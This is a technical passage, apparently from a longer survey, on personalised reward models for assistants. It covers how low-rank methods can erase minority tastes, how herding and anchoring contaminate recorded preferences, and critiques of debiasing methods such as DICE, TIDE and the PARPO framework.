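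In a larger test on PRISM, replies from this method won 76.7% of comparisons with unpersonalised ones after five answers from the user. Replies that followed instructions written by the participants won 61.9%. The judge in this test was a language model playing each user. This makes the results weak evidence, because *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* found that even strong language models agreed with human ratings of personalised responses about as poorly as trained reward models did.

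LoRe uses the same factorisation with a simpler construction. Bose and colleagues take an existing reward model that turns each response into 4,096 numbers, and learn one matrix that converts these numbers into a few base rewards. Each user's weights on the base rewards must be non-negative and add up to one. For new PRISM users with about four comparisons each, the paper reports 71.0% accuracy, against 61.0% for one shared reward. For users in the training data, the figures are 71.0% and 64.0%. Both gains are hard to trust, because when Eldagla and colleagues reran the released code with its formatting bug fixed, the method did no better than the reward model it started from.

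*One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes a meta reward modelling method that learns starting weights for a new user from many earlier users, then adjusts them with the new user's few comparisons. It trains the starting weights and the base functions so that the reward predicts well after the adjustment. A user who has answered nothing gets the shared starting weights, which play a similar role to the group average in shrinkage.

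### How a minority can disappear

All these methods must decide how many patterns to keep, and this decision can remove a small group's taste altogether. Suppose eight users want only A and two want only B. If A and B are separate columns, the eight have the row (1, 0) and the two have the row (0, 1). A rank-one model may keep a single pattern. The best fit by squared error keeps A:

$$8 \times (1, 0),\; 2 \times (0, 1) \quad\longrightarrow\quad 8 \times (1, 0),\; 2 \times (0, 0)$$

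The model reproduces the eight users' rewards exactly. It gives the other two a reward of zero for everything, so it predicts that they have no preference between A and B. The fit is good by the usual measure, since it accounts for 80% of the table. The model's single pattern would represent the preference for B instead only if the two users wanted B more than twice as strongly as the eight want A. With a second pattern, the model would reproduce all ten users' rewards exactly.

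The result depends on how the two tastes are related. If the table had a single column for the difference between A and B, with +1 for the eight users and −1 for the other two, one pattern would fit everybody. Shenfeld and colleagues allow negative weights, so one base function running from informal to formal can fit users who prefer either end. In LoRe, a single base reward would give every user a weight of one, so the best fit would predict an 80% chance of choosing A for all ten users, including the two who always choose B.

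With signed weights, the model is therefore most likely to miss tastes that the majority has no view about. If eight users care only about length and two care only about cited sources, no weight on length can express what the two want. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest choosing the number of base functions by finding the point where additional patterns explain little of the data. This rule is sensible for average accuracy, but a taste that few people share explains little of the data, however strongly they hold it. A designer who uses the rule should also check the users whose choices the retained patterns explain worst.

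Graph methods filter out patterns in user behaviour more gradually than low-rank factorisation does. *How Powerful is Graph Convolution for Recommendation?* (2021) proves that LightGCN and low-rank factorisation are both special cases of one smoothing framework. Factorisation drops the patterns beyond its rank limit, while LightGCN's propagation weakens those that vary sharply between connected users.

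In the example of the ten users, LightGCN does no harm to the two who want B, because nothing connects them to the eight who want A. If all ten also chose a popular item C, that one shared choice would cause leakage in both directions. In the second layer, each of the two would get 40% of their coefficients from people who want A, while each of the eight would get 10% from people who want B.

### Borrowing from a prototype

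A more recent approach sorts users into types and borrows information from other users of the same type. *P-GenRM* describes a reward model that writes out its reasoning. From a user's past comparisons, the model produces a short description of the person and a set of weighted criteria, then scores responses against them. The system converts the descriptions into embeddings and sorts them into 50 clusters. After some further training, the centre of each cluster becomes a prototype.

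To score a response for Ana, the system evaluates it several times using her own history. It also finds the prototype nearest to her, picks the users most similar to her in that prototype's cluster, and evaluates the response as each of them would. The final score adds the average of her own evaluations to the average of theirs. Other people's evaluations make up half of the score whether Ana's history contains three comparisons or thirty, whereas the shrinkage rule would lower their share as her history grew.

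The results on PRISM, which come from real participants, allow a direct comparison of own and borrowed evidence:

| Evaluations from the user's own history | Evaluations from similar users | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 65.32% |
| 16 | 0 | 66.66% |
| 32 | 0 | 67.65% |
| 16 | 8 | 68.06% |
| 16 | 16 | 64.61% |
| 0 | 8 | 57.65% |

Adding the preferences of eight similar users to sixteen evaluations based on the user's own history raised accuracy by 1.4 points. Adding another sixteen evaluations based on the user's own history instead raised it by 1.0, and the difference between these gains is smaller than the standard errors. Much of the gain from borrowing other users' preferences is therefore also available from repeated sampling. The similar users' preferences alone gave an accuracy of 57.65%, nearly eight points below a single evaluation based on the user's own history. One reward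 fitted to everybody's comparisons reached 63.27%, although it had a different design. Two earlier personalised methods, VPL and PAL, also scored below this shared reward, at 58.25% and 56.74%.

Doubling the number of similar users from eight to sixteen reduced accuracy by more than three points, to below the level reached without borrowing from other users. The similar users' combined weight was half in both cases, so the likely cause is that the additional users were poorer matches. A designer should therefore tune the number of similar users on real users' held-out comparisons, and include zero among the options.

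## Checking whether recorded choices were copied from others

Even well-matched neighbours can make a user's learned reward less accurate if they made their choices because other people had. When fifty of Ana's neighbours have booked the same hotel, the assistant counts fifty judgements in the hotel's favour. If many of them picked it from the top of a list of popular hotels, their bookings may provide only as much evidence as three independent choices. The bookings alone don't show whether others' choices influenced people, because a good hotel and a much-copied one can have the same record. Researchers have therefore run experiments that control what people see to study herding, in which people rate or choose differently because they saw others' ratings or choices.

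### How much copied choices are worth

Suppose that *m* neighbours each give a judgement that differs from the true average of their group by a random error of variance $s^2$. If any two of these errors have correlation *c*, the variance of the neighbours' average is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left(m s^2 + m(m-1)\,c\,s^2\right) = s^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{m}\right)$$

Adding neighbours reduces the part that is divided by *m*, but not the rest. The average over *m* neighbours with correlation *c* is as informative as an average over $m/(1+(m-1)c)$ independent neighbours. For fifty neighbours with a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.2 independent neighbours. Even a million neighbours would be equivalent to no more than 1/*c*, or 3.3. The table gives the equivalent number of independent neighbours for other cases.

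| Correlation between errors | 10 neighbours | 50 neighbours | 1,000 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 34 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

A correlation of 0.01 between two people is too small to notice, but with a thousand people it removes nine tenths of the evidence. A designer can't estimate *c* from the neighbours' overall agreement, because people with the same taste agree without copying anybody, and the formula counts only the errors they share.

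In the earlier shrinkage example, the assistant gave the neighbours' average a weight of 0.8. With fifty independent neighbours who each supplied four observations, Ana's expected error would be 0.054. If copying gives the neighbours' estimates a correlation of 0.3, her expected error rises to 0.113. A designer who knew about the copying would lower the weight to 0.61, which would reduce the error to 0.098. The error is larger still if Ana used the same list of popular hotels as her neighbours.

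### The effect of one false vote

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested herding on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive one false upvote, one false downvote or no false vote. Random assignment was necessary because a good comment may attract both early and later upvotes without any herding.

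A false upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote a comment and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. The mean score on the site was 1.9, so the average gain was about half a vote. But in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, Aral reports that a false upvote also made a comment 30% more likely to reach a score of 10 or above.

False downvotes had no lasting effect. They led some readers to vote a comment down, but more readers voted it up, apparently to correct a score they thought unfair. Duncan Watts, a sociologist who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that this asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's users were generally positive. Designers therefore can't assume that users elsewhere will correct unfair low scores.

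Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says that the false upvotes brought in more voters, but the researchers found little evidence that these were a different kind of person who would have liked the comments anyway. The proportion of upvotes also rose within groups of similar users, so at least some people changed their opinion. Aral describes changing his own on a restaurant site, where he meant to give three stars but gave four after seeing a glowing review beside the rating button.

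MIT News reports that herding also varied by topic. It occurred for stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, "fun" or general news. A single correction for all topics would therefore remove genuine opinion from some and leave copied opinion in others.

### The same songs in eight separate markets

An interaction graph often stores choices rather than votes, and users can copy those from others too. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) offered 14,341 people 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others, divided among eight "worlds", also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

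They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. The first version displayed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. The second displayed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

In both versions, downloads were more unequally distributed in each of the eight worlds than among people who chose independently. Success was also less predictable, in that a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger with the sorted column. The comparison between versions is less well controlled than the others because 36% of participants were female in the first version and 74% in the second, although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

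Quality still affected how well a song did. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's success among the independent participants. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs' market shares varied the most between worlds.

The counts seem to have worked largely by influencing which songs people played. In the first version, 30% of plays led to a download when people saw the counts and 29% when they didn't. In the second, the figures were 40% and 39%. These averages could hide opposite changes for popular and unpopular songs, but they don't suggest that the counts made people like what they heard more overall. The median participant played only one song, so a download is some evidence that the person liked the song but hardly any evidence that they preferred it to the other 47. Similarly, if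 a neighbour of Ana's looked at only one hotel and booked it, the booking is some evidence that they liked the hotel but hardly any that they preferred it to the others.

A follow-up in 2008, *Leading the Herd astray*, inverted the displayed popularity of the songs in a market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The inversion did not last across the whole market, partly because the very best songs recovered. According to *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, this can happen when enough people ignore the crowd and choose the better option, which gives later people a reason to choose it too. A reward trained before the recovery would still reflect the false ranking. If only a small group likes an item, few people could start its recovery.

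### When a prediction changes the user's own rating

Other people's choices can also get into the user's own data when a recommender shows a prediction based on those choices and then asks the user for a rating. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) had people re-rate films. With no prediction on the screen, the new ratings were consistent with the old ones. When the system showed a "prediction" one point above or below the original rating, the new ratings moved in the same direction.

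Those participants had to remember how much they liked a film. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) studied people who had just seen something for the first time. In the first study, everyone watched the same comedy episode and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw an invented prediction of their rating, either 1.5 or 4.5, supposedly calculated for them personally. Viewers who saw no prediction gave an average rating of 3.22.

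| When and how viewers saw the prediction | Mean rating after a prediction of 1.5 | Mean rating after a prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode, before rating it | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as being in early development | 2.83 | 3.08 |

The prediction had about the same effect whether people saw it before or after the episode. It therefore seems to have influenced how they chose a rating rather than how they experienced the programme. When the researchers presented the system as tentative, ratings no longer differed statistically significantly between high and low predictions. An assistant that people trust may therefore influence them more easily.

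The third study used jokes, and the researchers raised or lowered real collaborative filtering predictions by up to 1.5 points. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for each point of distortion, although the effect varied widely among the 61 participants. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) also describes the effect as linear.

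Suppose the assistant always shows Ana her neighbours' average before she rates something, and her rating moves 35% of the way towards it. After a hundred ratings, the shrinkage rule in the earlier example gives the neighbours a weight of 0.14 in her reward. Their true weight is 0.44, because they also account for 35% of what the assistant treats as her own data. More ratings collected this way cannot bring it below 0.35. If the assistant instead shows a prediction that also uses her earlier ratings, the neighbours' influence fades, but more slowly than the rule assumes.

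The same effect makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. If the system's prediction is one point too high and the user's rating moves up by 0.35, the measured error is only 0.65. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) calls this influence of recommendations on later ratings "preference pollution". It adds that designers routinely use the affected ratings both to retrain a system and to measure its accuracy.

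### When ratings recover from early copying

Copying doesn't necessarily distort an average forever. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems*, model each new rating as a mixture of the crowd's opinion and the population's own. In the simplest version of their model, the probability that the next person gives rating *m* is

$$\gamma\,\beta_m + (1-\gamma)\,\alpha_m$$

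Here $\beta_m$ is the share of earlier ratings equal to *m*, $\alpha_m$ is the share of the population whose own opinion is *m*, and $\gamma$ is the strength of herding. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the first person gives one star, everybody after them gives one star too.

Xie and colleagues prove that the displayed ratings converge on the population's true opinion as long as $\gamma$ stays below some limit smaller than 1. This holds even after any finite number of fake ratings. The system must also weight ratings suitably when it averages them. If $\tilde w_i$ is the newest rating's share of the total weight after *i* ratings, the conditions are

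$$\sum_i \tilde w_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_i \tilde w_i^2 < \infty$$

New ratings must keep enough weight to correct old mistakes, but not so much that the average never settles. A simple average meets both conditions. Weighting each rating by its place in the sequence, so that the hundredth counts a hundred times as much as the first, also meets them.

Convergence can be extremely slow, though. With a constant $\gamma$ and a simple average, the expected error left by a false first rating shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-(1-\gamma)}$, where *n* is the number of ratings. Without herding, ten ratings reduce the error to a tenth. With $\gamma$ = 0.5 this takes about 130 ratings, and with $\gamma$ = 0.8 about 140,000. Weighting ratings by their place in the sequence cuts the last figure to about 730 but makes the average noisier. Xie and colleagues found that giving recent ratings a suitable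 amount of extra weight sped up convergence by 41% in data from Amazon and by 62% in data from TripAdvisor, where they estimated that herding was stronger.

The proof assumes that an item's raters are a random sample of the population, and that the crowd influences them in proportion to how common each rating is. A list sorted by popularity may break the second assumption, since the top item can attract attention far out of proportion to its lead. In the song experiments, the differences between worlds stayed roughly stable as more participants arrived, with little sign of convergence at that scale.

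Full convergence would make the item mean accurate, but the assistant can't learn Ana's particular tastes from that mean. Individual ratings would still be partly copied, so the assistant would have much weaker evidence for deciding who her neighbours are. Suppose two people have identical tastes, and each gives their own opinion half the time and otherwise repeats a random earlier rating. Once the item means have settled, the correlation between the two people's differences from those means will be only 0.25, whereas it would be 1 without herding.

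### What to record and when to hide other people's choices

Correcting the ratings afterwards is unreliable. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) describes an attempt to adjust ratings that people had given after seeing a prediction. The paper calls this approach "very problematic", most likely because the influence differs so much between users and items, and recommends preventing the bias when collecting ratings. Statistical methods for removing conformity from recorded choices also work better if the designer knows what people saw. For each choice or rating, the system should therefore store:

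- the options on the screen and their order, including the ones that the user didn't choose;
- any vote counts, average ratings, reviews or predicted scores that the user could see, with their values at that moment;
- whether the agent recommended the item or selected it by default;
- whether the user had tried the item yet.

The system has to save these details when someone makes a choice, because a count that is 4,000 today may have been 12 when Ana's neighbour saw it. It also needs to distinguish choosing something from liking it. Adomavicius and colleagues note that many confirmed Amazon purchases end in one- or two-star reviews.

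The simplest protection is to hide other people's ratings and the system's own prediction until the user has submitted a rating. Hiding them only until the user has tried the item isn't enough, since predictions shown after the comedy episode affected ratings about as much as those shown before it. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) found that graphical displays of a prediction biased ratings less than numbers did, but no format removed the bias.

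Blind collection has a drawback, because people use popularity to find things worth their time. As a compromise, Reddit has since 2013 let moderators hide the scores of new comments for a set period. A travel assistant can display popularity while Ana is choosing a hotel and hide it when asking her how the stay was. This protects her rating, but popularity can still influence her booking, so the assistant should treat the booking as weaker evidence than the rating.

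Blind ratings from a different group of people are a poor guide to the amount of herding. MIT Sloan Management Review describes an experiment in which 66 students rated a music CD without seeing earlier ratings. Most of their scores were in the middle of the scale, while the same CD's ratings on Amazon were heavily concentrated at five stars. Herding could explain the difference, but so could people's tendency to buy music they expect to like.

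A designer can avoid this problem by hiding the display from a random sample of users. In the television studies, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about one point. With that much variation, a test with about 230 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of a quarter of a point. A large service can run a test of this size, and the result would show how its own display affects its own users.

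For choices, the designer can copy the song experiment and give random groups of users separate popularity counts. Suppose there are eight groups of 700 travellers, and on average 20% of each group visit the observation tower. If they chose independently, that share would vary between groups with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points instead. Dividing the variance of a single yes-or-no choice (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16) by the variance between groups (0.05² = 0.0025) gives 64, so each group of 700 supplies as much evidence about the tower's appeal as 64 independent people. This corresponds to a correlation of only 0.014 between the choices of two people in the same group.

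Comparisons of two replies from a language model are easier to protect from herding, because the user needs to see only the request and the replies. Bookings, purchases and public votes are more exposed to it. The experiments used comments, songs, television and jokes, so the figure of 0.35 may not apply to an agent's outputs. A designer who can collect only a few blind ratings should use them in the test data first. Otherwise, a system that influences its users' answers will score higher on accuracy for doing so.

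## Separating a user's own interest from conformity

Most interaction graphs hold years of choices with no record of what people could see when they made them. To use these choices, a designer has to estimate afterwards how much conformity contributed to each one. Methods for doing this assume that choosing an obscure item is stronger evidence of personal interest than choosing a popular one. Few people visit the moss garden to follow the crowd, so Ana's visit probably reflects a liking for gardens. Her trip up the observation tower may reflect a liking for views, or only the tower's fame.

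### Rating models with a conformity term

The simplest corrections apply to ratings. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey of the field, describe a model that predicts ratings mainly from the mixture

$$(1-\omega)\,t_{ui} + \omega\,a_{ui}$$

Here $t_{ui}$ is an ordinary recommender's prediction for user *u* and item *i*, $a_{ui}$ is the average of the earlier ratings, and $\omega$ is the strength of conformity. Decision trees then combine this mixture with the number and distribution of earlier ratings.

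Suppose Ana gives a hotel 3.6 stars after seeing an average of 4.5. The mixture puts her own opinion at 3.0 stars if $\omega$ is 0.4 and at about 3.4 if $\omega$ is 0.2. A designer can measure $\omega$ by hiding the average from a random sample of users. Otherwise, the model has to infer $\omega$ from the same ratings that need correcting. Chen and colleagues say the weakness of such methods is that they require assumptions about how the data arose.

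A single $\omega$ also treats all users alike. *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a sports lover who buys a bicycle for its features and an office worker who buys the same one because it sells well. A correction based only on the bicycle's popularity would discount both purchases equally.

### Separate embeddings for interest and conformity

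Zheng and colleagues' method, DICE, gives every user and every item two embeddings. The score is the sum of two inner products:

$$s_{ui} = \langle u^{\text{int}}, i^{\text{int}} \rangle + \langle u^{\text{con}}, i^{\text{con}} \rangle$$

Recorded choices constrain only the sum of a user's interest and conformity. A total of 5 could be 4 points of interest and 1 of conformity, or the reverse. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many splits give the same total, and they narrow these down by assuming that conformity favours the more popular of two items.

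Suppose Ana chose the moss garden but never went to the much more popular wax museum. If conformity gives the museum 2 points and the garden 0.5, her interest in the garden must exceed her interest in the museum by more than 1.5 points for the garden to have the higher total. She also chose the tower but never went to a little-known sculpture park. The tower's popularity alone could explain that choice, so the method draws no conclusion about her interest.

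DICE therefore trains the interest embeddings only on pairs in which the unchosen item is the more popular one. It trains the conformity embeddings on both kinds of pair, and fits the sum of the two to all the choices. A further term in the training objective pushes the two sets of embeddings apart. Because small differences in popularity are weak evidence, it samples only unchosen items whose popularity differs from the chosen item's by at least a set margin.

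A user may leave an item unchosen because they don't know it exists, as may be the case with Ana and the sculpture park. She has probably heard of the wax museum, which is another reason to learn more from pairs in which the unchosen item is popular. But the assumption about conformity fails for people who avoid crowds. If Ana skipped the museum because of its queues, DICE would record a stronger interest in moss gardens, and her assistant would recommend more of them instead of other quiet places.

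Adding DICE to LightGCN raised recall among the top 20 recommendations from 13.8% to 18.1% on MovieLens film ratings and from 10.3% to 14.2% on Netflix data. The popularity rule seems to cause the gain. With a simpler recommender on MovieLens, DICE raised recall from 12.9% to 16.3%, but recall was only 12.7% when the researchers drew the unchosen items at random instead of using the rule.

These tests favour the method. Zheng and colleagues sampled the test choices so that popular and obscure films appeared about equally often. A system can do better on such a test by recommending fewer popular films, whether those films became popular through copying or through merit.

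Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil*, instead tested whether each method ranked the items that users later rated highly above the other items those users rated. DICE's recall among the top three was 17.1% on film data from Douban, 42.0% on Amazon CDs and 25.8% on the review site Ciao, compared with 17.2%, 42.2% and 26.4% for ordinary matrix factorisation, which has one embedding for each user and each item. DICE was therefore no better at predicting which items users would like among those they chose to rate.

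### When choices cannot reveal the cause

Items are often popular because they are good, so a correction that removes popularity also removes evidence of quality. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) proves that choices alone cannot always separate quality from popularity. In their model, the chance that someone picks an item depends on the sum of its quality, its popularity effect and its position on the screen. The popularity effect grows with each selection until it reaches a ceiling.

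The table adapts their counterexample to two hotels, ignoring position. It gives the values after both hotels' popularity effects have reached their ceilings.

| | Quality | Popularity effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, hotel A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Case 1, hotel B | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Case 2, hotel A | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Case 2, hotel B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

Hotel A is better in the first case and hotel B in the second. But if the assistant offers either hotel on its own, 73% of people accept it in both cases, so further bookings provide no information about which hotel is better. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that for every ranking method, there is some problem of this kind on which its losses grow in proportion to time.

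They also show that separation is possible when the features that determine quality and those that determine the influence of popularity vary sufficiently independently across users. Their algorithm's cumulative loss then grows roughly with the square root of time, so the average loss per recommendation falls towards zero. A designer can create useful variation by showing popularity counts to some randomly chosen users and hiding them from others.

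Zhao and colleagues look for the variation in time instead. Their method, TIDE, assumes that quality stays constant while conformity depends on recent clicks. It scores an item as

$$\tanh(q_i + c_i^t) \times \text{softplus}(m_{ui})$$

where $q_i$ is the item's quality, $c_i^t$ is the conformity effect at time *t*, and $m_{ui}$ is the match between the user and the item. The function softplus keeps the match positive. The conformity effect adds up past clicks and gives older ones less weight. After training, the method sets $c_i^t$ to zero and keeps the other two parts.

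On the test with users' later ratings, TIDE reached 17.7%, 43.6% and 27.0%, a small improvement over matrix factorisation on all three datasets. Its underlying assumption is open to question, because a hotel can get worse, and a sudden rush of visitors may include many people whom it doesn't suit. Zhao and colleagues found that many items received lower ratings when they were more popular. They attribute this to conformity, but a change in the audience would have the same effect.

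Discarding popularity altogether can also lead to worse choices. In the simulations in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2017), some popularity bias raised the average quality of what people chose, provided they also explored enough. With too little exploration, it amplified the lead of items that had become popular early by chance.

### A conformity branch in an agent's reward

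The 2026 framework from the earlier example of a day in Tokyo applies the split to agent training. It trains agents with Personalized Anchor Reward-Decoupled Policy Optimization (PARPO), and also includes a learned model of each user's preferences and a memory of reusable skills.

The preference model first learns from users' written profiles, then applies LightGCN to a graph of users and items. One small network turns the resulting user embedding into an interest embedding, and another turns it into a conformity embedding. A third network sets the weights on the two, and the model combines them as

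$$u_{\text{fused}} = s\left(\alpha_{\text{int}}\,\hat u_{\text{int}} + \alpha_{\text{conf}}\,\hat u_{\text{conf}}\right)$$

The hats mean that both embeddings have length one. The weights add up to one, and *s* is a scaling factor. The personalised score is the inner product of this combined embedding and an embedding of the agent's action.

To score an action that is not in the graph, the model finds the known items with the most similar text. Half of the action's embedding comes from the graph embeddings of those items and half from the action's own text. If the agent proposes a dawn walk through the harbour and a tour of the fish market is among the similar items, the score may depend on who took that tour.

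TIDE sets conformity to zero after training, but this framework keeps it in the final score, so even a perfect separation of interest from conformity would leave copied preferences in the reward. The interest branch can also bring in other users' preferences, because LightGCN has already mixed its input embedding with theirs. For example, a neighbour's genuine love of early starts can enter Ana's reward through this branch.

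### A running baseline for each user

PARPO handles general task quality and personal preference separately. For general quality, it compares each response with the others in its group, as GRPO does. For personal preference, it also keeps a running mean $m_u$ and variance $v_u$ of each user's past rewards, which the researchers call an anchor. The baseline and the resulting training signal are

$$b = \max\left(\bar R_{\text{group}},\; m_u - \gamma\sqrt{v_u}\right), \qquad A = \frac{R - b}{\sqrt{v_u}}$$

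where *R* is the response's personalised reward, $\bar R_{\text{group}}$ is the group's average and $\gamma$ sets how far below the user's usual level the baseline may fall. The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training adds *A* to the signal for general quality, with a weight on each.

Suppose Ana's rewards usually average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 1. The agent produces four poor responses that score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. GRPO would make the response that scored 0.4 more likely, because its score is above the group's average of 0.3. PARPO's baseline is 0.5, so the personal signal makes all four less likely.

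The PARPO paper also argues that GRPO is biased when it pools rewards from users with different typical scores. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that GRPO's normalisation favours dominant preferences and suppresses minority ones. The problem arises only if a group mixes users. The prompts in PARPO's main benchmark include the user's profile, so if each group contains responses to one prompt, all the responses in a group are for the same user. In that case, PARPO's gain over GRPO would have to come from the user's history or the separate treatment of general quality.

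Subtracting a personal baseline from a user's rewards doesn't remove the influence of other people's choices. If those choices add 1.5 points to the reward for a market tour, subtracting the same baseline from the tour and a late morning in the garden leaves the gap between them unchanged.

### What the experiments show about the split

The main benchmark, ETAPP, tests personal assistants on everyday tasks for 16 invented users. A language model gives each result three ratings from 0 to 5, for personalisation, proactive help and sound procedure, and the judge score is their total divided by 15. With a four-billion-parameter model, the full framework scored 0.7708, compared with 0.7411 for SkillRL, the strongest competing method.

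The researchers then removed parts of the framework:

| Version | Personalisation | Proactive help | Procedure | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full framework | 4.23 | 3.48 | 3.84 | 0.7708 |
| No interest branch | 3.85 | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.7188 |
| No conformity branch | 3.72 | 3.41 | 3.69 | 0.7214 |
| No learned reward model | 4.00 | 3.53 | 3.88 | 0.7604 |
| No personalised reward at all | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.73 | 0.7208 |
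| No baseline for each user | 3.90 | 3.37 | 3.60 | 0.7247 |

Removing the interest branch lowered the judge score by 0.0520, and removing the conformity branch lowered it by 0.0494. Yet removing the whole learned model, including both branches, lowered it by only 0.0104. (The published table gives the difference for the interest branch as 0.0588, but the component scores confirm the judge score of 0.7188.)

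The likely reason is that an agent without the learned model still has another personalised reward. ETAPP supplies its own personalisation score, which the competing methods also received, and an agent trained on that score learns directly from something close to the test. When only one branch is missing, the agent presumably still trains on the learned model, which has lost part of what it needs to score actions properly. Both versions with a missing branch scored about the same as the version with no personalised reward.

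The large drops therefore don't measure the benefit of separating interest from conformity. A direct test would replace the two branches with a single embedding, but the ablation doesn't include that version. The learned model as a whole added about 0.01 to the judge score. The table doesn't show variation between runs, so even that gain could be partly due to chance.

The training formula gives a more basic reason for doubt. For each chosen item *i*, the loss that trains a branch is

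$$-\log \omega_i \;-\; \frac{u \cdot i}{\tau} \;+\; \log \sum_j e^{\,u \cdot j/\tau}$$

Here *u* is that branch's user embedding, *i* and *j* also stand for item embeddings, and $\tau$ is a constant. The weight $\omega_i$ is meant to make the branches differ. It equals $e^{1-p_i}$ in the interest branch and $e^{p_i}$ in the conformity branch, where $p_i$ is the item's popularity on a scale from 0 to 1.

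The weight appears only in the first term, which equals $-(1-p_i)$ or $-p_i$, apart from a negligible constant. Neither expression contains trainable parameters, so the term changes the reported loss but not the embeddings. The researchers present this formula as matching their implementation. Unless their code differs, popularity gives neither branch a training signal.

Both branches then have the same objective, and the default settings weight them equally. If their networks have the same design, swapping the names "interest" and "conformity" would leave the total loss unchanged. A separate penalty pushes the two embeddings to be perpendicular, but there are infinitely many ways to split an embedding into perpendicular parts. The ablation is consistent with the labels being interchangeable, since removing the "conformity" branch reduced the personalisation score more than removing the "interest"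 branch did.

A working version would multiply the rest of the loss by $\omega_i$. The interest branch would then learn up to 2.7 times as much from the least popular item as from the most popular one, and the conformity branch would do the opposite. The branch names would then reflect a difference in training, though not necessarily in why people chose the items. The researchers caution that the split does not prove separation.

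ETAPP could hardly provide such proof, because its 16 users are invented and have no known amount of copying for a method to recover. The framework's other test uses data from real merchants on a Chinese wholesale platform. With the smaller model, the framework earned an overall reward of 0.811, compared with 0.763 for SkillRL. But it scored 2.896 out of 4 for matching the merchant's profile, and the best competing method trained on the same model scored 2.894. Nearly all of the improvement came from other criteria, such as whether the agent's claims rested on traceable data.

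In a blind comparison, 15 human experts also scored responses to 20 ETAPP tasks. The framework had the highest average, and its largest lead was in relevance to the user. This supports the system as a whole, but it can't show whether the split helped, because all the alternatives were different systems. The experts were also judging on behalf of invented people. The researchers name the study's small size as a key limitation.

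### Whether conformity is a bias

All these methods treat conformity as an error to remove or at least isolate. Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2022), in *The Bandwagon Effect*, argue that it is not a bias in the statistical sense. They use a like-or-dislike version of Xie and colleagues' herding model, in which each rating mixes the person's own opinion with the ratings so far. Let *p* be the share of people who would like an item without any influence. The first person rates independently, so the expected rating is *p*. The second person's rating mixes their own opinion with the first rating. Both have expected value *p*, so the second rating does too. The same argument applies to every later rating.

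The average can still be badly wrong. Suppose 60% of visitors would like the tower, but everyone copies the first visitor. If this happened a hundred separate times, about sixty runs would end in universal approval and forty in universal rejection. The average over all the runs would be right, but the assistant has data from only one. Knyazev and Oosterhuis show that the average may never converge to *p* when the crowd's influence grows with its size. None of the corrections they tried had both theoretical guarantees and reliable performance.

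Their result means that copying can make an item look worse as well as better, so a correction that only lowers the scores of popular items does nothing for good items that had an unlucky start. Lowering the highest averages may still make sense, since a lucky start is one way for an item to get to the top. The result depends on people copying praise and criticism equally. Muchnik and colleagues found that readers corrected false downvotes but not false upvotes, and under that kind of herding the expected rating would exceed *p*.

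Another objection is that wanting what other people have can be a real preference. Tennenholtz and colleagues distinguish two reasons for choosing a popular item. People may use popularity as a rough guide to quality they can't judge in advance, or they may value the popularity itself, for example because they can discuss a popular film with more friends. In the second case, a system that ignores the role of popularity in people's choices may serve them reasonably well.

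If Ana goes up the tower because her friends will ask about it, the tower's popularity belongs in her reward. Popularity depends on other people's behaviour, but including it isn't leakage, because it matches what she wants. This supports keeping a conformity term, as the PARPO framework does, but the term should reflect how much Ana herself values popularity. The assistant should then treat her neighbours' visits as evidence of how popular the tower is, and not also as evidence that she likes views.

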